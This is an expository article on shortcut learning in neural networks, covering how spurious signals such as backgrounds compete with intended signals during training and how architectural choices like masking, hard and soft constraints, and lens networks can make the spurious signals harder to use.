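# Network architectures that make spurious signals harder to use than the intended signal

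## Intended signals, spurious signals and the part that architecture plays

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. This procedure does not specify how the network should reach the answers, so the network can score well by relying on a property of the data that its designers did not intend it to use.

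The standard illustration is a network trained on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Nearly all the cows stand on green pasture and nearly all the camels in desert. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

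The shape of the animal is the intended signal here, the property of the input that the designers want the network to base its prediction on (many papers call it the core feature). The colour of the ground is a spurious signal, which correlates with the label in the training photographs but not in the conditions where people will use the classifier. A network that relies on the ground has learned a shortcut, a solution that does well on the training distribution by using a spurious signal. Exposing the shortcut requires a shifted test set, in which the spurious signal no longer correlates with the label as it did in training, such as photographs of cows on beaches and camels on lawns. Photographs held out from the original set will not expose it, because the cows in them also stand on grass.

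Which signal counts as spurious depends on the purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. If the goal is to sort the pictures by habitat, the background is the intended signal and the bird is the spurious signal. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that careless sampling creates. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, better sampling would remove that correlation. But even a perfectly representative collection of cow photographs would contain a lot of grass, because cows spend their time on it.

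The cow and camel classifier is a thought experiment, although later papers sometimes report it as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). That paper instead showed that a commercial image tagger did worse on cows when they stood on a beach, and then measured the wider problem on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each camera's background hardly changes. The paper's classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at camera locations it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new ones. The gap gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost to shortcuts, although some of it may come from the new lighting and viewing angles at new locations.

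### Why more of the same data does not settle it

Collecting more photographs is the obvious remedy. To see why it disappoints, write P for the distribution that the training photographs come from, and R_P(f) for the average loss of a classifier f on that distribution, the loss being a number that grows with the error of a prediction. Suppose for simplicity that every cow in P stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that goes by shape and one that goes by ground then give the same answer on every photograph that P can produce:

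R_P(f_shape) = R_P(f_ground)

The equation holds for any number of photographs. A larger sample brings the measured error closer to R_P but does not change the gap between R_P and the loss on a shifted distribution P′, where the two classifiers differ.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. Its experiments covered images, medical scans, text and health records. Networks that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights, did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses.

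Real collections usually contain a few exceptions. If one cow in twenty stands off the grass, the ground rule makes some errors and the training loss favours shape, but only weakly. Background colour "barely hurts the loss", as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) puts it, and a large network can learn the ground rule for most photographs and memorise the rest. More data from the same source adds exceptions only in the same small proportion. With the fixed cameras of Beery and colleagues, for example, more pictures from one location show much the same background.

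Training today's models on very large datasets has not removed the problem either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,364 questions built around 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The best model got 37.1% right. The benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o, one such model, had already answered wrongly, so the low score is partly due to selection and does not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes models of this type as prone to rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

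The problem is harder when a network that uses the spurious signal predicts better than one that uses only the intended signal. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show. If so, the ink carries information available nowhere else in the image, and the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it. More of the same data will not remove this advantage, and any method that makes the network rely less on the ink will lower its score on the original test set.

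### Four sources of inductive bias

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Every learner has such a bias. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) explains that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, generalisation requires some preference among functions, and any such preference helps on some problems and hurts on others.

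Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace a network's inductive bias to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure. Researchers have used each of these to counter shortcuts.

Researchers can break the correlation in the data itself by photographing cows on beaches or by editing existing pictures until the background no longer predicts the animal. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic pictures of this sort raised accuracy to 78.40%.

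Changing the loss function makes the shortcut score badly on data that still contain the correlation. One widely used method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever group of examples has the highest loss, such as cows off grass. Arjovsky and colleagues instead divide the photographs by origin, say a country where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do, and look for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in both. The link between ground and label varies from country to country, so a classifier that relies on it should fail this test. However, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) warns that penalties of this kind, computed from training error, may accept solutions that use spurious features.

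Optimisation offers subtler controls, chiefly the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates made networks more robust to spurious signals on a variety of datasets and architectures, apparently because the loss on examples that contradict the spurious signal comes to dominate training. This seems to conflict with older work, summarised by Geirhos and colleagues, in which large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share. Shortcuts are often such patterns, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain.

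Methods that counter spurious signals by changing the training data or the loss tend to need information that designers lack. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. The most consistent method adds edited counterfactual pictures to the training set. The other four depend on group labels, which record whether the spurious signal is present in each example, and people rarely have time to write these by hand. Examples that break the correlation were also so scarce in the validation data, which is used to choose a method's settings, that the choice became unreliable.

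An architecture constraint is a limit that a network's structure sets on what the network can compute or computes easily. It needs no labels for individual exceptions and can work even when the training data contain no exceptions. However, the designers must know the form of either the intended or the spurious signal in advance, precisely enough to build a structure around it. Changing the architecture affects which solutions the network can reach and how much training they take, whereas changing the data or the loss affects which solution scores best.

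A model's structure can also keep it from using the intended signal. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn from unlabelled data to flag unusual inputs, and found that many gave correct answers based on the wrong features. It attributed this mainly to the models' structure, which left them unable to detect the relevant features no matter how much data they had.

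### The parts of a network

A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes on a new list. A network is a stack of layers, and its depth is the number of layers. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. An activation function is a fixed curve that the network applies to each weighted sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. If all the activation functions were straight lines, the whole stack would amount to a single weighted sum.

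A convolution applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, so it responds to a local pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. Attention computes a new value for each element of a set, such as each word in a sentence, as a weighted average over all the elements, with weights that depend on how well the elements match. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word, an image patch or an object inside the network.

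A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows how much the choice among such parts can matter. They trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and location predicted the label equally well. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, so it had learned location and nothing useful about shape.

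This is unsurprising for a fully connected layer, because a star in one corner and the same star in another involve entirely separate weights, and nothing in the layer's structure marks them as the same thing. According to a footnote to the experiment, a convolutional network by design could not take this shortcut. Elsewhere the article makes the milder claim that convolutions make location harder to use. That claim is safer, because a convolution still passes on where it found a pattern, and a later fully connected layer can use that information.

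### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint makes some functions impossible for the network to express, while a soft constraint only makes them harder to learn or use. This distinction recurs throughout the subject.

Both are easy to build into the cow and camel classifier. For a hard constraint, let a fixed first layer replace the red, green and blue values of each pixel by their average. No setting of the later weights can then distinguish a green from a beige with the same average. (Grass still has a different texture from sand, so the network has lost the colour of the ground and may yet find the ground.)

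One soft constraint is to have the first layer keep the colour but multiply it by a small number ε, say 0.01. If c is the colour value and w the weight that the network learns for it, the output depends on colour through the product wεc, so the effective strength of the colour signal is a = wε. The network can still reach any value of a if w is large enough. But plain gradient descent, the basic training procedure, changes w in proportion to ε, and therefore changes a in proportion to ε². With ε = 0.01, the network picks up colour 10,000 times more slowly than it would without the scaling, and meanwhile it may have learned to predict most of the labels from the animal's shape. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* applies the same scaling in reverse to make its test problem difficult. The animal's signal has a hundredth of the background's scale, and the background matches the animal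 in 95 to 99% of examples.

Some researchers think hard constraints are mostly a mistake. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a model should be able to represent any solution that might describe the data, but should prefer the likelier ones. He points to networks with a soft preference for a symmetry such as rotation, which often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in when it held exactly, and much better when it held only approximately. He also cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which are image networks built on attention, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do. Convolution guarantees this consistency in theory, but side effects of sampling the image on a pixel grid break the guarantee in practice. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise argues that a large language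 model's soft constraints shape its inductive bias more than the hard limits on what it can express.

This argument for soft preferences is persuasive for ordinary generalisation but weaker when spurious signals are present. Wilson's soft preferences succeed on imperfect symmetries because the training data show where the symmetry fails and the network can adjust. When the training data favour the shortcut, as with the ink marks, that same flexibility lets training undo the preference. A hard constraint still holds, provided that the designers were right about what to exclude and left no second route to the same information. If they excluded the wrong thing, no amount of data will correct the mistake. The choice of structure therefore depends on which designs make the intended signal easier to use than the spurious one, how well they keep it easier when the training data favour the spurious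 signal, and how much flexibility they give up.

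## What makes one signal easier for a network to use than another

To make the intended signal easier to use than the spurious one, a designer needs a measure of ease that is separate from how well each signal predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a signal's predictivity, which is how often the signal alone gives the right training label, from its availability, which is how easily a given network can extract the signal from the input and use it. Grass in the cow photographs is highly predictive and, because it fills so much of the frame, probably highly available too. Ordinary photographs mix the two properties, so Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could set each one separately.

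### Two signals with adjustable strength

Each generated example has a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers. The number z_c carries the intended signal and z_s the spurious one. For a given label the pair follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with means yμ_c and yμ_s, a variance of 1 for each number and a correlation σ between them. A positive value of either number therefore points to the label +1 and a negative value to −1. The predictivity ρ is the probability that a signal's sign matches the label, and it depends only on the mean:

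ρ = Φ(μ)

Here Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below μ. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

The network does not receive z_c and z_s themselves. The procedure multiplies each by its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional space and adds the results to form the input x:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

A signal's availability can vary in two ways without changing its predictivity. The first is amplification, α, which represents a wider range of values or repetition, as when a background covers thousands of pixels. The second is nesting, η, the number of layers of a random nonlinear network that the signal passes through before it enters x. A deeply nested signal is still present, but the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

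### How much use of the spurious signal is too much

A network that gives the spurious signal some weight may only be doing good statistics. Take predictivities of 0.9 for the intended signal and 0.85 for the spurious one, with a correlation of 0.6. The most accurate classifier on such data adds the two signals with weights in these proportions:

intended: μ_c − σμ_s = 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66

spurious: μ_s − σμ_c = 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27

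It gets about 90.7% of examples right, compared with 90% using the intended signal alone. The optimal weight on the spurious signal falls to zero only when its predictivity drops to about 0.78.

Hermann and colleagues therefore measure a network against this optimum. They run it on 900 probe inputs, spread evenly over the possible combinations of z_s and z_c, and compute

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| )

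where n is the number of probes and ŷ_i is the decision on probe i, coded as 0 or 1. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the spurious signal and −1 for one that uses only the intended signal. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. In the example above the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67, so a network that leaned equally on both signals would have a shortcut bias of about 0.67.

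A network with a shortcut bias of zero can still lose accuracy if the spurious signal changes. Suppose the spurious signal came to point to the wrong label as often as it now points to the right one, with everything else unchanged. The optimal classifier's accuracy would fall from 90.7% to about 75%, while a classifier that ignored the spurious signal would stay at 90%. Shortcut bias measures how much more a network relies on the spurious signal than its training data justify, and the network's architecture might explain this excess.

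### What raises the bias

In the main experiments, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples, fixed the intended signal's predictivity at 0.9, and averaged results over ten runs. Their default network was fully connected, with eight layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. When both signals had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one with more amplification. When the spurious signal was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53.

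The structure of the network changed the size of the effect. Bias rose as the researchers added layers, with a predictivity of 0.85 and the spurious signal amplified 64 times as much as the intended one. In a two-layer-deep network with equal predictivities and an amplification ratio of 32, ReLU and the S-shaped tanh both produced more bias than a linear activation function. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear models stayed relatively unbiased. As expected, networks also preferred a shallowly nested signal to a deeply nested one of the same amplification.

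To test whether the result held for images, the researchers represented each signal as the colour of a shape, using a circle for the spurious signal and a square for the intended one. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The bias grew as they enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to five times that area. At a ratio of four to one, the network favoured the circle even when its colour predicted the label less well than the square's. This helps explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than anything else.

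The researchers could not set availability directly in natural images, so they inferred it. They trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Faces labelled "attractive", with smiling as the spurious signal, gave a similar result. This inference is weak evidence on its own, because it attributes to availability anything that predictivity doesn't explain. Editing the pictures gave stronger evidence, as the networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they deleted patches of the background, removed its colour or added noise to it.

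### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues support the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks with a proof for networks that have one hidden layer. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how strongly a small training step on the input x′ moves the network's output on the input x. In a very wide network, this function hardly changes during training, and learning separates into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. With squared-error loss and learning rate r, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks with time t as e^(−rλt), so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

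The proof asks what happens to the network's predictions after a slight change in the amplification of one signal. In the linear network only one pattern has a non-zero eigenvalue, and it runs along the line between the two class averages. Rescaling a signal makes the prediction larger or smaller without changing its shape, so the network is no more sensitive to one signal than to the other. The ReLU network has two such patterns, and rescaling changes their mixture. Which signal it is more sensitive to depends on the sign of

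α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

Greater availability can thus make up for lower predictivity. For the predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 used above, the spurious signal prevails once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the intended signal.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the network is very wide, each class forms a tight cluster, and a quadratic curve replaces the exact ReLU kernel. The difference between the two signals appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity calculation, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The paper calls shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but this claim is stronger than the proof supports, and much of the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

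The kernel can also be used to measure availability without synthetic data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) take a candidate labelling of the training images, such as "water behind the bird", and compute how closely it aligns with the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and for a dataset of celebrity faces had higher availability than the true labels. However, the researchers found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which partly biases the comparison toward this result. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the spurious signal, and the patch's measured availability rose as it grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

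### Three ways for a structure to act

Taken together, these results suggest three ways for a network's structure to work against a shortcut:

- It can make the spurious signal inexpressible, so that no setting of the weights lets the signal affect the output. A first layer that averages red, green and blue does this to some differences of colour.
- It can raise the cost of the spurious signal by reducing its amplification or by adding to the steps needed to extract it. Multiplying the colour value by a small ε is an example.
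- It can lower the cost of the intended signal by building part of the computation into the network. Convolution does this for shape.

If an architecture cannot express a signal, the network cannot use it. If the architecture only makes a signal harder or easier to use, the network's choice still depends partly on how well each signal predicts the label. To exclude or weaken a spurious signal, designers must know what it is and where it enters. To make the intended signal easier to use, they need to know something about how to compute the right answer, but may not need to list everything that could go wrong.

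### Why a linear network is not the cure

Depth and nonlinear activations raise the bias, so a shallow or linear network should reduce it, but a linear network helps only if it can express the intended signal. It could do so in the data of Hermann and colleagues, where the best boundary between the classes is a straight line, but many intended signals require a nonlinear boundary.

The standard counterexample is exclusive-or (XOR), and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) builds its theory on it. Each input contains three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each −1 or +1, along with irrelevant values. The label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they match. The spurious signal x₃ equals the label in most examples. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label on its own, so a linear model that minimises squared error gives both zero weight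 and relies entirely on x₃. It misclassifies every example where x₃ differs from the label, and more data or longer training will not help. A linear network can therefore follow the shortcut completely even without a bias toward available signals, because the shortcut is the only one of the two signals it can represent well.

Linear networks can also favour a shortcut when the intended signal is linear. Lim and colleagues dispute the assumption of tightly clustered classes in the earlier proof. They model the data as clusters, some large (cows on grass) and some small (cows on sand), with averages at right angles to one another. Training a linear network to the optimum with squared-error loss then gives cluster k an influence of size

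w_k = π_k m / (V + π_k m²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. Set m to 1 and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. If V is 0.001, their influences are almost equal, at about 1.00 and 0.98. If V is 0.1, they are 0.82 and 0.33. Real images vary a great deal within each group, so the second case is the more realistic.

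Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can also make a model rely on a spurious signal. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which only correlates with the core. It measures reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core with an unrelated one, much like swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. The expected reliance is zero without a penalty and positive with one. It is still increasing at the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss, so tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data leads the model to use the spurious part. The paper also shows that a nonlinear model with a fixed random hidden layer behaves like linear regression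 with an extra penalty, whose strength depends on the number of parameters.

A simple network is a good choice when the intended signal is also simple. If the intended signal is more complex than the spurious one, limiting the network to simple functions first takes away its ability to use the intended signal. Common networks already tend to fit data with simple functions, which is called simplicity bias, and a stricter limit can make them rely even more on the spurious signal.

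### How signals compete during training

A more available signal has an early advantage, and training can make that advantage last. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the idea into a general account of training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

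Under this loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the margin, which grows with the network's confidence in the right answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the network reaches a margin of 4 on a cow photograph from the grass alone, the photograph has about 96% less influence than it had at a margin of 0, and the weights that respond to shape barely change. *Gradient Starvation* proves a version of this for two coupled features in a network that behaves linearly in its weights. The stronger the dominant feature is, the less the network responds to the weaker one at the end of training.

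In the paper's small demonstration, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two groups of points, using both their horizontal and vertical positions. After a slight shift made the groups separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard regularisers did not restore the curve, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did, because it stops the margins from growing so large. Lim and colleagues show that this remedy is limited, because as the penalty grows, the boundary in their linear model approaches the one that squared-error loss produces, which already favours the larger clusters.

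LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze how x₃ and the XOR signal compete in a nonlinear network, without simplifying its training. At first the weights on both signals grow exponentially, but x₃ receives an additional push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input values. Once x₃ dominates the output, the large margins suppress further growth of the XOR weights. When the data contains very few exceptions, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even if there is enough data to learn XOR in the absence of x₃. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a simpler condition for the spurious feature to take an early lead in very wide networks, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α reflects how frequent the spurious correlation is. At α =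 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature.

The lead need not be permanent. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires the share of exceptions q to shrink towards zero as d grows. When q stays fixed and is large enough, their simulations show the network learning XOR later in training. An idealised calculation for a single neuron explains why. The weight on x₃ stops growing when the exceptions pull it down as hard as the other examples push it up, and from then on the XOR weight grows at the rate

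R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

The rate is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and about 0.09 with 1%, so the intended signal needs more than four times as long to catch up in the 1% case. Consistent with this, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that simpler or more predictive spurious features delayed learning of the core feature. However, a network with an unlimited supply of fresh examples eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious one was right 99% of the time. The spurious feature remained in a separate group of neurons, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the same division.

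The training method also affects which signal a network uses. On a similar artificial task, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, relied heavily on the simple spurious feature. Networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the core feature. But switching to Adam made no difference in the demonstration from *Gradient Starvation*, so the benefit seems to depend on the task. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that the randomness of small batches favours core features, while computing each step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts. Their experiments on coloured digits were consistent with this, and they also found that adding noise to the images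 strengthened the shortcut. However, their theory assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, so it cannot explain how an architecture would help the core subnetwork to form.

Designers can use gradient starvation to favor the intended signal, because the theorem applies to whichever of two features is stronger. If the architecture makes the intended signal the stronger one, the examples it classifies confidently lose their influence, and the weights that respond to the spurious signal receive little further training. This works only to the extent that the intended signal predicts the labels. Skin-cancer photographs with ambiguous lesions keep their influence and may continue to strengthen the weights that respond to ink.

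## Keeping the spurious signal out of the network's input

The most direct way to stop a network from using a spurious signal is to remove the signal before the first trained layer. Only the intended signal is then present during training, so the two don't compete. Designers have to find a way to remove all of the spurious signal without removing the intended one.

### What the data-processing inequality guarantees

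The argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero when the two are independent. Let S be the spurious signal, X′ the input after the cut and Z the output of any later layer. The network computes Z from X′ alone, so the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, gives

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X′)

If the right-hand side is zero, no depth, weight setting or amount of training can make Z depend on S.

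On real training data the right-hand side is rarely zero, because the intended signal itself correlates with the spurious one. Suppose half the pictures show waterbirds and 95% of all the birds appear on a matching background. A picture of the bird alone still carries about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to name its background, since the kind of bird predicts it. This does no harm, because it adds nothing to what the bird already shows. The useful condition therefore holds the intended signal C fixed:

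I(S; Z | C) ≤ I(S; X′ | C) = 0

When this condition holds, replacing the background behind a bird does not change the network's outputs, so accuracy on a shifted test set with the same birds equals accuracy on the ordinary one.

A cut achieves this only if the spurious signal can be separated from the intended one, whether by place (the background around a bird), by channel (colour versus brightness) or by time (the previous action versus the current picture). The cut also has to preserve the intended signal, because the inequality applies to that signal too, and no later layer can restore what the cut removes. The same reasoning applies to cuts deeper in the network, such as the relational bottleneck, which withholds the objects' own features from later layers.

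### Masking the image or masking the features

The simplest cut by place is a mask m that is 1 on the object and 0 on the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared two places to apply it. If h is the main body of the network and g the final classifier, then

early masking: y = g(h(x ⊙ m))

late masking: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

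where ⊙ multiplies position by position and m′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature map, the grid of numbers that h produces.

Late masking deletes the features at background positions, but by then background information has spread to the remaining positions. A position's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its features. It is 3 pixels wide after one 3-by-3 convolution and 21 pixels wide after ten in a row, and it grows much faster in networks that shrink the image along the way. In a vision transformer, every patch can take in information from every other patch in the first attention layer. A feature at the bird's wing may therefore contain information about the water behind it.

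The researchers trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species and tested them on the same species with new backgrounds pasted in. A separate segmentation network, trained on outlines of the birds, supplied the masks. The table gives accuracy after training all layers of a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B).

| Training | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary test | ConvNeXt-B, new backgrounds | ViT-B, ordinary test | ViT-B, new backgrounds |
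|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 89.62% | 76.20% | 89.38% | 68.36% |
| Late mask | 88.76% | 78.42% | 90.73% | 74.76% |
| Early mask | 90.31% | 87.01% | 91.37% | 88.81% |

Early masking raised accuracy on new backgrounds by 11 to 20 points and did not lower it on the ordinary test. As the receptive-field explanation predicts, a smaller ConvNeXt's accuracy on new backgrounds rose from 77.19% with the mask after the last stage to 81.22% with the mask one stage earlier and 87.95% with the mask on the image. Part of the transformer's leak came through its class token, an extra embedding that gathers information from the whole image. When the classifier used only the average of the patch features, late masking reached 84.50%, still below the 89.22% for early masking.

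These masks depend on outlines that few datasets have. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, replaced them with a first network that receives the whole image and learns, from class labels and some assumptions about what object parts look like, which patches belong to the object. A second transformer classifies those patches alone. Its attention layers compute

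softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M)V

where QKᵀ/√D scores how well each pair of patches matches, V holds the values to be averaged, and M is −∞ for any pair that includes a masked patch and 0 otherwise. The softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero. A yes-or-no mask has no gradient to train on, so the method applies the hard mask when computing the output and substitutes a soft one, with values between 0 and 1, when adjusting the weights.

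This design reached 86.2% on the birds with new backgrounds, close to the 88.8% with supervised masks. The researchers also tested it on cats and dogs, with the dogs mostly outdoors in training and all the animals indoors in the test. Accuracy on the harder group was 88.6%. Removing the second network, which turns the design back into late masking, lowered this to 75.5%. Replacing the hard masks with soft ones lowered it only to 86.3%, and lowered accuracy on the birds by 0.4 points. By these figures, the position of the mask matters far more than its hardness, although the paper treats hard masks as necessary to prevent leakage.

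The inequality protects only the second network, because the first receives the background and can select it. When the method used eight parts instead of four on the cats and dogs, one part covered indoor furnishings, and removing it by hand raised accuracy on the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7%. Without the assumptions about parts, when only classification drove the selector, accuracy was 79.1%. Chest X-rays are harder because the drainage tubes that indicate a treated collapsed lung lie inside the chest. On the difficult group of X-rays, the method scored 65.9 and late masking scored 48.1, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

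### What the outline of a mask gives away

A mask can reveal information through its own shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this for a related practice, in which researchers delete pixels to test an explanation of a network's decision. With Y for the label, M for the mask and X′ for the masked image, they split the available information as

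I(Y; X′) = I(Y; X′ | M) + I(Y; M) − I(Y; M | X′)

The first term is the information the remaining pixels add about the label once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask gives about the label. The third is zero whenever a network can work out the mask from the masked image, because the masked image then carries all the information in the mask. This happens when every deleted pixel turns black. In their example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. If the mask covers the object, the position of the hole gives the answer.

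Masking a spurious signal can leave all of its information in the image. If designers black out the doctors' ink marks in the skin-cancer photographs, each marked photograph will contain a black ring where the ink was, and the network can still use the ring to tell which lesions the doctor found suspicious. Blacking out the same border region in every photograph would avoid this, but only if no ink falls outside the border. The other option is to fill the hole so that the network cannot detect it. Rong and colleagues fill it with noisy estimates of the missing pixels, and they note that the mask and the filled image cannot be fully independent if both depend on the label.

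Masking the background around a bird is safer, because the outline that remains is the bird's own shape, which is part of the intended signal. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that for classes such as obelisks and sunglasses, the shape of the masked-out object conveys much of the class. But the network that draws the outline makes errors. In the 2023 bird experiments, the overlap between predicted and true bird masks fell from 96% on ordinary photographs to 92% on the new backgrounds, so these errors may still carry a little information about what is behind the bird.

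Masks also disturb networks that were not trained with them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional networks that misclassified pictures when a small region was removed from anywhere in the picture, apparently because they relied on the mask's pattern. In the bird experiments, a ConvNeXt-B with a classifier trained on whole pictures dropped from 88.00% to 77.52% when the test pictures were masked. Training the classifier on masked pictures brought it back to 85.69%.

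### A lens network that edits out local cues

Masking the background requires the designers to know where the spurious signal is. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, tried to find it automatically, on the assumption that shortcuts such as logos and hospital markers are smaller than the features that matter. They placed a small image-editing network, the lens, in front of the classifier. One part of it produces an attention map A, with values near 1 where the image should change, and another produces replacement content R. The classifier receives

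I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

The lens trains to make the classifier fail while the classifier trains to succeed, so the lens learns to remove whatever the classifier currently depends on. Two limits stop it from erasing the object. The attention part has little capacity and can locate only simple patterns, and a penalty applies once the average of A exceeds a chosen share ρ of the image:

penalty = max(ρ, average of A) − ρ

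The researchers added a small dot to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the dot's colour gave away the class. A classifier trained on these pictures got 28.5% of clean test pictures right without the lens and 70.5% with it, compared with 75.1% after training without any dot. When the dot's position gave away the class, the lens raised accuracy from 41.9% to 69.0%. The lens helped less with a watermark across whole pictures of geese and pelicans, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%.

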